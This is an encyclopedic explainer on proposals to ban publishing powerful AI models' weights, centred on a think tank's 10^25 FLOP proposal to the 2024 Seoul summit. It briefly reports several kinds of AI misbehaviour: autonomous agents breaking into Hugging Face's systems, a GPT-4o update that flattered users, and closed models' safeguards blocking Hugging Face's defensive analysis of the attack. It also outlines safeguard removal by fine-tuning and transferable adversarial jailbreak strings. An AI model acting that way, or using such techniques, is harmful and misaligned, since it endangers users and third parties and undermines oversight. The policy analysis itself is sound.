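# Proposals to prohibit the release of powerful AI models' weights, including the 2024 Seoul summit proposal

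## What releasing weights means and what a prohibition has to define

Since 2023, several policy proposals have called on governments to ban AI developers from publishing the weights of their most powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. A think tank then named the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) sent one proposal to the governments that met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. It called for a ban on the open release of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Other proposals include those in a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department and in bills put before the US Congress in late 2026. Supporters stress that nobody can recall weights once they are published. Opponents answer that much research and business depends on published weights, and that a ban in one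 country would move the work to another.

### Weights and the ways of sharing a model

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, software shows the model many examples and adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs improve. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the weights from the architecture (the code that lays out the model's structure), the training code, and the inference code that runs the finished model. Most of the money goes into producing the weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the weights are stored in files that anyone can copy, and in 2023 those files usually totalled less than 256 gigabytes.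 A programmer who has the weights but not the inference code can write that code or have a language model write it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Outsiders either have no access to the model or use it through a hosted service, such as a chatbot or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, which means training it further on additional data. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training.

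Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open-source release also includes the training data and code, under a licence with few or no restrictions. According to the libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, open weights let people run a model, while open source lets them build a similar one. Most models that the press and their makers call open source are only open-weight. Meta called Llama 2 open source, although its licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and barred anyone from using its outputs to train other language models. The distinction matters less for a prohibition than for software developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, whatever else the developer withholds and whatever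 the licence forbids, because people who mean harm can ignore a licence.

### What a copy of the weights allows

A customer of a hosted model sends requests and receives answers on the provider's terms. Someone who has the weights can run the model offline on their own machines, inspect its internals, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware, merge it with other models, fine-tune it on any data, and pass the result on.

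They can also remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Filters sit outside the model. Seger and colleagues note that a user could disable the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Trained refusals are part of the weights themselves, and further fine-tuning can undo them. Adding a dangerous ability that the model never had is harder and takes a suitable dataset, computing power and some skill. Open weights can also help people attack other models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used two open models to compute strings of characters that, when appended to a request, made the models obey it. The same strings then worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

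Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This barrier does not protect against misuse of smaller models.

Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully contain its abilities, because a rival with access to a hosted version can train another model on its outputs. This method, called distillation, may transfer part of the stronger model's ability to a new model, which the rival could then publish.

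### No recall and no oversight

Every proposal for a prohibition rests on two facts: nobody can recall weights once they are published, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or enforce its safeguards.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies. It could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it. Sites that distribute weights, chiefly Hugging Face, can take a model down, and the *International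 AI Safety Report 2026* regards that as a real barrier to casual misusers. It does little against determined ones, who can get a copy from someone else. Weights can also spread without such sites. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Releasing a model's weights reduces oversight because people can then run the model on their own computers. The operator of a hosted service can check who its customers are, screen requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, but none of these controls apply to a copy on a private computer. Some oversight can remain, because many people use open-weight models through commercial hosts such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. Kapoor and colleagues note that these hosts know which models they are running and could cooperate with developers on monitoring. Closed models can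 also be misused, since users can get around their safeguards with cleverly worded requests, a practice known as jailbreaking.

Hardly anyone disputes either fact. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, helped produce the framework by Tse and colleagues, which describes open release as one-directional. People disagree about how much danger follows and whether it outweighs the benefits of open release.

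### What open release provides

The plainest benefit of releasing weights is low cost, since users pay only for the computing power to run the model. Any firm with servers can offer the model to customers, and competition among those firms pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. Groups that cannot afford to train a model can adapt a released one, for instance to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

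Hospitals, banks and public bodies, for which privacy matters most, can run an open-weight model on their own premises and keep patient or client records there. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* gives this as a reason to encourage open models, since many businesses and governments hold data they cannot send to an outside vendor.

Researchers need weights for interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, and for some safety research. Weights also let them repeat experiments. Kapoor and colleagues complain that closed developers regularly retire models, after which nobody can check results obtained with them. They add that weights are not always enough, because finding out whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data also requires the data.

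Two events in the summer of 2026 showed the value of independence from a supplier. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Such a shutdown would not have affected a business running downloaded weights. Then in July, autonomous AI agents, later traced to OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Manhattan Institute, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack, and its staff completed the analysis on their own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

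People on both sides of the argument accept most of these benefits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in July 2026. But he disagrees with advocates of open weights who claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the reverse, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. Most proposals would also apply only to models above some threshold, so weaker open models would stay available. The loss from such a ban is therefore the gap between the best model it permits and the best one developers would otherwise publish.

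### The events of 2023

The political argument began after the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked. Meta had offered them only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent. On June 6 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), they acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment. They asked whether Meta had guidelines for withholding a model from the public, for example because of its capability or size. The next day Hawley proposed requiring licences for companies working on generative AI, one of the principles in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, from his office.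 Experts who spoke to VentureBeat for *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Meta still published the weights of Llama 2 in July, for anyone to download. Later that year Seger and colleagues made an early research case for limits. They judged that open release had done more good than harm so far, but that some highly capable models of the near future would be too risky and should not be released openly, "at least not initially". They also argued that governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

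### Five questions for any prohibition

Neither the senators nor the researchers had drafted a rule. Anyone drafting one has to decide what triggers it, which act it forbids, whom it binds, what the penalty is and how far it applies across borders. Proposals that sound alike often differ on these points.

The trigger for a prohibition can be an amount of computing, a tested capability or a judgement of risk. A compute threshold is measured in FLOP (floating point operations), the individual additions and multiplications that make up training. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can work this out before training starts, and a regulator can check it. But compute is only a proxy for danger,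 and there is no agreement on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, which cover more than the release of weights. Their thresholds for prohibiting an activity outright differ by up to a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Any numerical threshold may also gradually become obsolete as algorithms and chips improve, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a review by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Llama 2 70B, a model nearly nine times larger, on several benchmarks. This is evidence against thresholds based on the number of weights, but not against those based on training compute (measured in FLOP), because a small model can make up for its size with longer training. Distillation is a more direct problem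 for compute thresholds, since it produces a strong model with far less compute than training from scratch. Some specialised models would fall below any likely threshold from the start, such as the biological design tools NTIA mentions, which have only hundreds of millions of weights.

A capability threshold applies to models that tests show can do a specified dangerous thing. It targets the danger directly, but a developer can find out whether a model crosses the threshold only after paying for its training, and the result is only as reliable as the tests. Testers also have to examine what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, because an attacker would use that version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, adopted a voluntary scheme of this type in December 2026. Inc. Russia reported that the company will rate each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and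 biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek may publish a model that trails the best open models once it passes set checks. A model that matches or beats the best open models also needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model equals the best closed systems in any of the four areas, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before publishing it, and it decides separately whether to offer the model as a hosted service.

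Under a rule based on judged risk, an official or a panel considers both the model's abilities and the circumstances of its release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold coherent but incomplete, because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can make faster use of it. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk an open release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already allow. Judged risk is the trigger that distinguishes most finely between cases, but it is also the hardest for developers to predict. It can also fail because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, a series of releases that each add an acceptably small risk can together add a large one.

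A law may prohibit publishing weights, hosting them or using them. Hosting can mean offering the files for download or running the model for paying customers, and a rule could cover either. A ban on publishing applies before any copy is loose, which is the only point at which a restriction can fully work. A ban on use applies afterwards and mainly binds people who obey the law. Amodei raised that objection to barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, since the people likely to misuse a model for attacks are seldom legitimate US businesses. Milder options listed by NTIA include staged release, in which access widens step by step, and access for vetted researchers only, although LLaMA's weights leaked within days under that arrangement, which counts against it.

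A prohibition has to define whom it binds, which is easy for the original developer and hard for everyone downstream. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, by the Manhattan Institute's count, each made by altering published weights. Someone could fine-tune a permitted model until it crosses a capability threshold and then publish it. A rule that applied only to those who train large models would not cover that person, while one that covered every derivative would require thousands of hobbyists and small firms to test their models.

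Seger and colleagues list fines, licensing requirements and liability among the penalties governments could use. No penalty can retrieve released weights, so penalties are useful only as deterrents, and they deter a company with assets far better than an anonymous leaker. Liability is also hard to prove, because the injured party must show which model caused the harm and open release removes most of the records that would show it.

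The hardest question may be how a prohibition would work across borders, because weights published in one country can be downloaded in others. NTIA observes that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does, and investment and talent may move to where the rules are looser. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones 36.5 percent, so a purely American ban on publishing would not cover the largest source. Amodei favours mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but concedes that even these tests would have to be global, with China taking part, to be effective.

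## The 2024 proposal to the Seoul summit: no open release above 10^25 FLOP

ICFG, a think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposed that governments prohibit the "open-sourcing of advanced AI models" trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Training compute was the ban's only criterion. The proposal appeared in *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024), a five-page briefing for the governments attending the AI Seoul Summit of May 21–22, 2024. The briefing also recommended that they agree to classify all models at or above the same threshold as high-risk and regulate them accordingly, prohibit the development of "long-term planning agents" until someone proves such agents safe, hold AI safety summits twice a year, and keep those summits focused on catastrophic risks.

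The briefing was meant as the next step after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there had acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm but had not agreed how to tell high-risk systems from the rest. As evidence of urgency, the briefing cited three new systems (the video generator Sora, the geometry solver AlphaGeometry and the programming agent Devin) and linked to the Gladstone action plan, which the US State Department had commissioned. The governments at Seoul did not adopt the ban. According to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), ministers issued a joint statement about the risks, and 16 companies promised not to deploy systems whose risks they could not keep within limits.

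### The argument for the ban

The briefing argues for the ban in one paragraph. Few organisations can train an advanced model, because training takes a lot of money and expertise, but using one to do harm can cost relatively little if its source code and weights are open to everyone. High-risk systems could help with persuasion, powerful bioweapons or cyberattacks. Who receives them is therefore "a matter of national and global security", and governments should not leave that decision to developers. According to the briefing, the limit "would not impede most innovation and scientific research" that relies on open models, because those models are usually too small to count as high-risk.

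The difference in cost is real, and it is why a ban on release appeals to people who would not support a ban on training. But it shows only that a dangerous model would be cheap to misuse, not that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, and the briefing offers no evidence about what models of that size could do in 2024. In a later note introducing the web version, CFG instead described 10^25 FLOP as the "unknown frontier", above which nobody knew how capable or how safe models were. That makes the proposal a precaution and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model's weights. The description was already a little out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-4, though only as a hosted service, more than a year before the summit, and training it probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

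The briefing leaves most of the drafting to others. It does not define "open-sourcing". Its argument mentions both source code and weights, so a developer who published only the weights might claim to be outside the ban, although the danger the briefing describes comes almost entirely from the weights. It does not discuss derivative models, websites that host files, or penalties. These omissions are normal in a text meant to influence a summit declaration. The briefing does address the cross-border problem, at least in form, since all the participating governments would make the commitment together. It also calls for later summits to work out a security protocol for open-sourcing. This protocol may have been meant to replace the flat ban in time, but the briefing does not describe what it would contain.

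### One class of models, two consequences

The ban applies to high-risk models, which the briefing defines purely by training compute. A model above 10^25 FLOP would become subject to regulation, the details of which the briefing leaves open, and its developer would be barred from releasing its weights. Because the same threshold triggers both, the proposal has no category for models that need oversight but are safe enough to release.

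Two of the plans for international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set separate thresholds, regulating training from 10^25 FLOP and prohibiting it only from 10^27. ICFG took its threshold from rules that impose requirements without a ban. As the briefing notes, a 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act attached duties to models above 10^25. Setting a threshold too low is a bigger mistake when it triggers a ban, because it removes a useful model from everyone who would have downloaded it instead of just wasting some effort on paperwork.

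Behrens and colleagues also want governments to prohibit the development of long-term planning agents, open or closed and at any level of compute, until developers know how to build ones that are transparent and fully controllable. They define these agents as systems that can devise and carry out complex, multi-step strategies, guided partly by rewards that people assign and partly by goals that the system generates itself and its makers cannot see. This ban is meant to prevent loss of control, while the ban on open release is mainly meant to prevent misuse and would let companies go on training large models and selling access to them.

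As written, the two prohibitions complement each other, but the one on planning agents could restrict open models more. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, is subtitled "Open Agentic Intelligence" and describes large-scale training on agent tasks. The model's training compute is well below 10^25 FLOP. Whether it would count as a long-term planning agent depends on whether it has hidden goals of its own, and the briefing acknowledges that existing tests cannot reliably detect such goals. Depending on how strictly regulators applied that definition, they could forbid most of today's agents or permit them all.

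### Which models cross the line

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

with N for weights and D for training tokens. The six comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or two operations. The software then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more.

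Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it published in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion weights, so its training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the limit. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts"). It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token, and only those enter the formula. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the limit and less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model still matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks.

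The same sum is possible for DeepSeek's next generation, because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives both inputs.

| Open-weight model | Released | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
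| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The formula's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 percent below the limit, too close to show whether the model exceeds it. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. In later training (post-training), DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions for mathematics, programming and other fields, and merged them into one model. If that took more than about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the total is above 10^25. The formula also omits some of the compute used to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. The model documentation from DeepSeek (2026) gives the number of weights and the licence but no figure for training compute.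 The ICFG briefing refers only to compute "used in training", which leaves unclear whether post-training counts. One of the plans in *How to Catch a GPU* avoids this problem by setting a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

Kimi K3, a larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released later in 2026, is almost certainly above the limit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Training a model of that size takes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used nearly that many for the much smaller Kimi K2, and if it used as many for K3 as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the total would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an unrelated family of open-source models, the largest of which uses 23.6 billion weights per token and would need about 70 trillion tokens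 to reach the limit. Training the smallest took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a three-hundredth of the limit.

### What the ban would cost

Behrens and colleagues wrote that their limit would leave most innovation alone, and they were right in the sense that it would not have affected any open model that existed at the time. Four weeks after the summit, Cottier, You and Martemianova (2024), in *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights*, counted 84 large models with downloadable weights and known training compute. Most had been trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, at most a tenth of the limit. Meta's Llama 3 70B, one of the largest, was just below the limit.

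That changed within weeks. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, and four have published weights: Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2. Kimi K3 very probably belongs with them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may too. Other recent releases may also qualify, so these are a minimum count for late 2026, but the true number is small compared with the more than 200,000 text-generation models that Hugging Face already hosted in 2025. There seem to be no open models far above the limit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the few models known or projected to exceed 10^26 FLOP are closed.

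A count of models understates the loss, however, because people build on the strongest ones. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allowed developers to train other models on its outputs, so one large release could improve many small models far below the limit. The gap in capability between the best forbidden model and the best permitted one matters more. In the second half of 2024, that gap was Llama 3.1 405B's lead over smaller models, and DeepSeek-V3 closed it after five months. In April 2026 there may have been no gap. DeepSeek described V4-Pro as the strongest open model yet, and it would have been legal on a narrow reading of "training".

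Kimi K3 reopened the gap. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers Kimi K3, the model was very near the frontier at release. On one test of office work done by agents, it came second only to Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. Losing it would hurt researchers who want to study a near-frontier system from the inside and companies that want to run one on their own premises. Few of them could use it directly, though, because running it takes a cluster of expensive processors. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even in the compressed form Moonshot distributes, which uses roughly half a byte per weight. The model was not a bargain for everyone else either, since Moonshot did not price its hosted version as a discount substitute for closed models.

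In its first two years, the ban would have done little harm and provided little protection, because strong open models kept arriving below the limit. DeepSeek's researchers judged that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. A government that believed such models could help build bioweapons would have had no power under the ICFG rule to stop that release, unless it counted compute from the later training phases. The rule would affect more releases as open models grow. DeepSeek's pre-training compute roughly tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, and another increase half that size would put its next model clearly over the limit.

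### Compute as a proxy for danger

Critics of compute thresholds object that compute measures how much work went into a model and is a poor guide to what the model can do or what harm it could cause. Their objection is strongest for comparisons between models from different years. Among models of similar age, compute and capability are linked closely enough that Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate training compute when a developer does not disclose it. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is reasonable for a quantity that varies a thousandfold, but large for a legal limit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the limit, but scored like a model that had taken 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with more than four times its compute.

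A clearer example comes from CFG's own 2025 report on open-weight models, *Beyond the binary*. It compared DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had flagged as potentially raising the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The May 2025 version of R1 scored higher on an aggregate of capability benchmarks. R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training, so its pre-training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10^26. If that is roughly right, the 2024 rule would have kept a model like Opus 4 closed but let DeepSeek publish a rival trained with about a fortieth of the compute. General benchmarks do not test weapons knowledge, so this does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but it does show how loosely capability tracked training compute within a year of the summit.

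Compute used after training widens the difference. Many recent models do better when they have more time to work through a problem before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU and US thresholds did not count this compute, and the ICFG threshold doesn't either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took a quarter of 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. With a large enough thinking budget, it came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks and matched GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, although it knew fewer facts and did worse on the hardest agent tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can set this budget. *Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to reach frontier abilities below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or enlarging an already trained one.

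ESM3, a specialised biology model that generates and analyses proteins, took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the ICFG limit. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission should place it in the AI Act's most strictly regulated class. The Act allows the Commission to do this for models below 10^25 FLOP. ICFG's proposal has no similar provision, so a developer could publish a small biology model however alarming it looked.

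Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the proxy is rough, but they value compute because developers can measure it early and with little dispute. The briefing calls it a "quantifiable, measurable lever" that singles out the most capable models. The EU's legislators reasoned similarly. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under the AI Act, developers should know before training ends that they will pass 10^25 FLOP, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance. A capability test requires a finished model. A compute limit also needs no expert testers, and a developer cannot get under it by training the model to do badly on a test.

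This is a better defence of rules about training than of rules about release. Stopping a model from being built requires a measure that works before the model exists, but a government that only wants to stop publication can test the model after training, while the developer still has the only copy. The developer would risk paying for a model it could not publish, but it could still sell access to it. The remaining advantages are predictability and low administrative cost, which are useful, particularly for governments that have no testing institute of their own.

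Developers can also measure training compute more easily than outsiders can. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it lists 22 more models that it believes fall below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can count them, but the ban has already failed by then, and outsiders still rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. The ICFG rule would need to require developers to report training runs and include some way of checking the reports. "Regulated accordingly" might cover both, but the briefing does not specify this.

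### A threshold meant to move in both directions

Behrens and colleagues wrote that the threshold must be "revised and adjusted downwards periodically" as algorithms and hardware improve. The web version, CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, keeps that sentence, but its introductory note, which is not in the PDF, says the threshold "should be raised" if models at or above it are released and people eventually judge them safe.

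Each instruction makes sense alone. If the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of ability, it has to fall as better algorithms make that level reachable with less compute. (Better hardware is a weaker reason to lower it, because it lets more developers afford 10^25 FLOP but does not make a model trained with that much compute any more capable.) The threshold has to rise, however, if it is meant to mark where knowledge ends, because experience with large models extends that knowledge.

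The two instructions could work together if safety findings carried over from one year to the next. Governments would raise the limit to the highest level of compute they had found safe, and keep it below the level at which danger begins. But a finding that a 2024 model is safe is weak evidence about a 2026 model trained with the same compute, because the newer model gets more ability out of it. Suppose governments had decided in early 2026 that Llama 3.1 405B was safe and had raised the limit to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. They would also have cleared DeepSeek-V4-Pro and probably Kimi K3, which are much more capable. No limit set in FLOP alone can permit Llama 3.1 405B and forbid V4-Pro, because the weaker model took more compute. A limit of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, low enough to catch V4-Pro, would also have banned Llama. To follow both instructions, a regulator would have to adjust the compute figure for progress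 in algorithms, which nobody can measure as exactly as compute, or exempt individual models that had passed tests. Either change would remove much of the simplicity that makes the rule attractive.

Lowering the limit would also undo the promise about innovation. A limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3 and equal the estimate for Kimi K2, and a limit of 10^24 would cover every model in the table above. But a fixed limit quickly becomes less effective at restricting capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI systems within a year or less. Training such models seldom takes close to 10^25 FLOP; a model with 32 billion weights would have to be trained on more than 50 trillion tokens to reach that figure. Any abilities the ban kept from open release would therefore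 probably appear in models under the limit after about a year.

The briefing's threshold was meant to separate a "small number" of high-risk models from all the others, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (61 to 528, depending on investment). The count above 10^25 would be higher. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

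The briefing does not say who would weigh all this. The twice-yearly summits it recommends would be an obvious place, but it does not give them the task, and governments that need consensus would be slow to update a technical number. The note on the website also does not specify who would judge a model safe, or on what evidence. If governments enforced the ban, the only models above the limit in public use would be closed ones, whose safety record depends partly on filters and monitoring that open release would remove. An uneventful record would not settle the matter for CFG, whose researchers wrote in *Beyond the binary* that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

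That report moves away from a compute-based ban and proposes tiers of access based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Most models would be released openly, while some frontier models of clear scientific value could be downloaded only by vetted researchers. Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and risk thresholds. CFG still regards a model's size as a rough guide to its abilities, but no longer as a perfect measure of ability or risk. CFG also asks whether some future models will prove too capable for any safe form of open release, which leaves room for an outcome close to the one it sought in 2024.

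## What governments and companies agreed at Seoul

None of the three texts from the Seoul summit restricts the open release of AI models. National leaders adopted a declaration, ministers adopted a longer statement, and 16 companies signed voluntary commitments. The companies came closest to what ICFG wanted, because they promised not to deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set themselves. If applied strictly, that promise would stop a company from publishing some models' weights.

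### What the governments signed

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on May 21, 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration, which the Australian Government published in full as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supports "risk-based approaches" to AI and cooperation between government safety institutes. It contains no thresholds and does not mention model weights. An annex calls for collaboration "based in openness", a phrase that refers to countries working together on safety science.

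Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day. They represented all ten countries from the leaders' meeting and others such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigations. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. The ministers named two abilities that could create such risks: helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries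 had never before agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

ICFG had proposed a training compute threshold that governments could adopt at once. The ministers put off choosing a threshold, and the criteria they suggested were a model's abilities, its safeguards and the circumstances of its use, with no mention of training compute. Their approach was also milder than ICFG's, because a developer that reduced the risk enough could still release the model. Two of their criteria, how well safeguards withstand attack and manipulation and how widely a model spreads, would weigh against open release in particular. But the ministers also promised to make AI resources easier to obtain for small firms, universities and "even individuals", an aim that open-weight models serve well.

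China took part in the ministers' meeting but is not among the signatories, although it had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park six months earlier. A ban adopted at Seoul would therefore have started without China, whose open-weight models are now downloaded more than any other country's.

### The companies' promise

Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies promised, "in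 the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The text mentions weights only as something to protect from theft before release. It does not define "deploy", but Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the thresholds as limits beyond which companies "won't release their models". Meta's framework also counts publishing weights as deployment.

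On that reading, the promise is much stricter for open models than for closed ones. Suppose tests show that a model without safeguards would give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If safeguards and monitoring bring the risk below the threshold, the company may sell access to a hosted version. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those protections. Unless its safeguards survive retraining, including by methods invented after the release, the remaining risk is that of the unprotected model, and the company would have to withhold the weights. The promise therefore works as a capability threshold for open release, and the company chooses the threshold and runs the tests.

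That helps explain why Meta and Mistral, which published weights, could sign, as could Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI). They could keep publishing weights until one of their models crossed a threshold they had set themselves. The commitments also cover only frontier models, and open-weight models have usually trailed the frontier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would arguably have been exempt for that reason even if DeepSeek had signed.

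### What other groups asked for

ICFG's request was unusual even among organisations that wanted the summit to take catastrophic risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, asked for binding guardrails, jointly developed risk thresholds and outside evaluations of advanced models, but not for a ban on open release. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit* (Bello, 2024), it mainly recommended that the national safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator.

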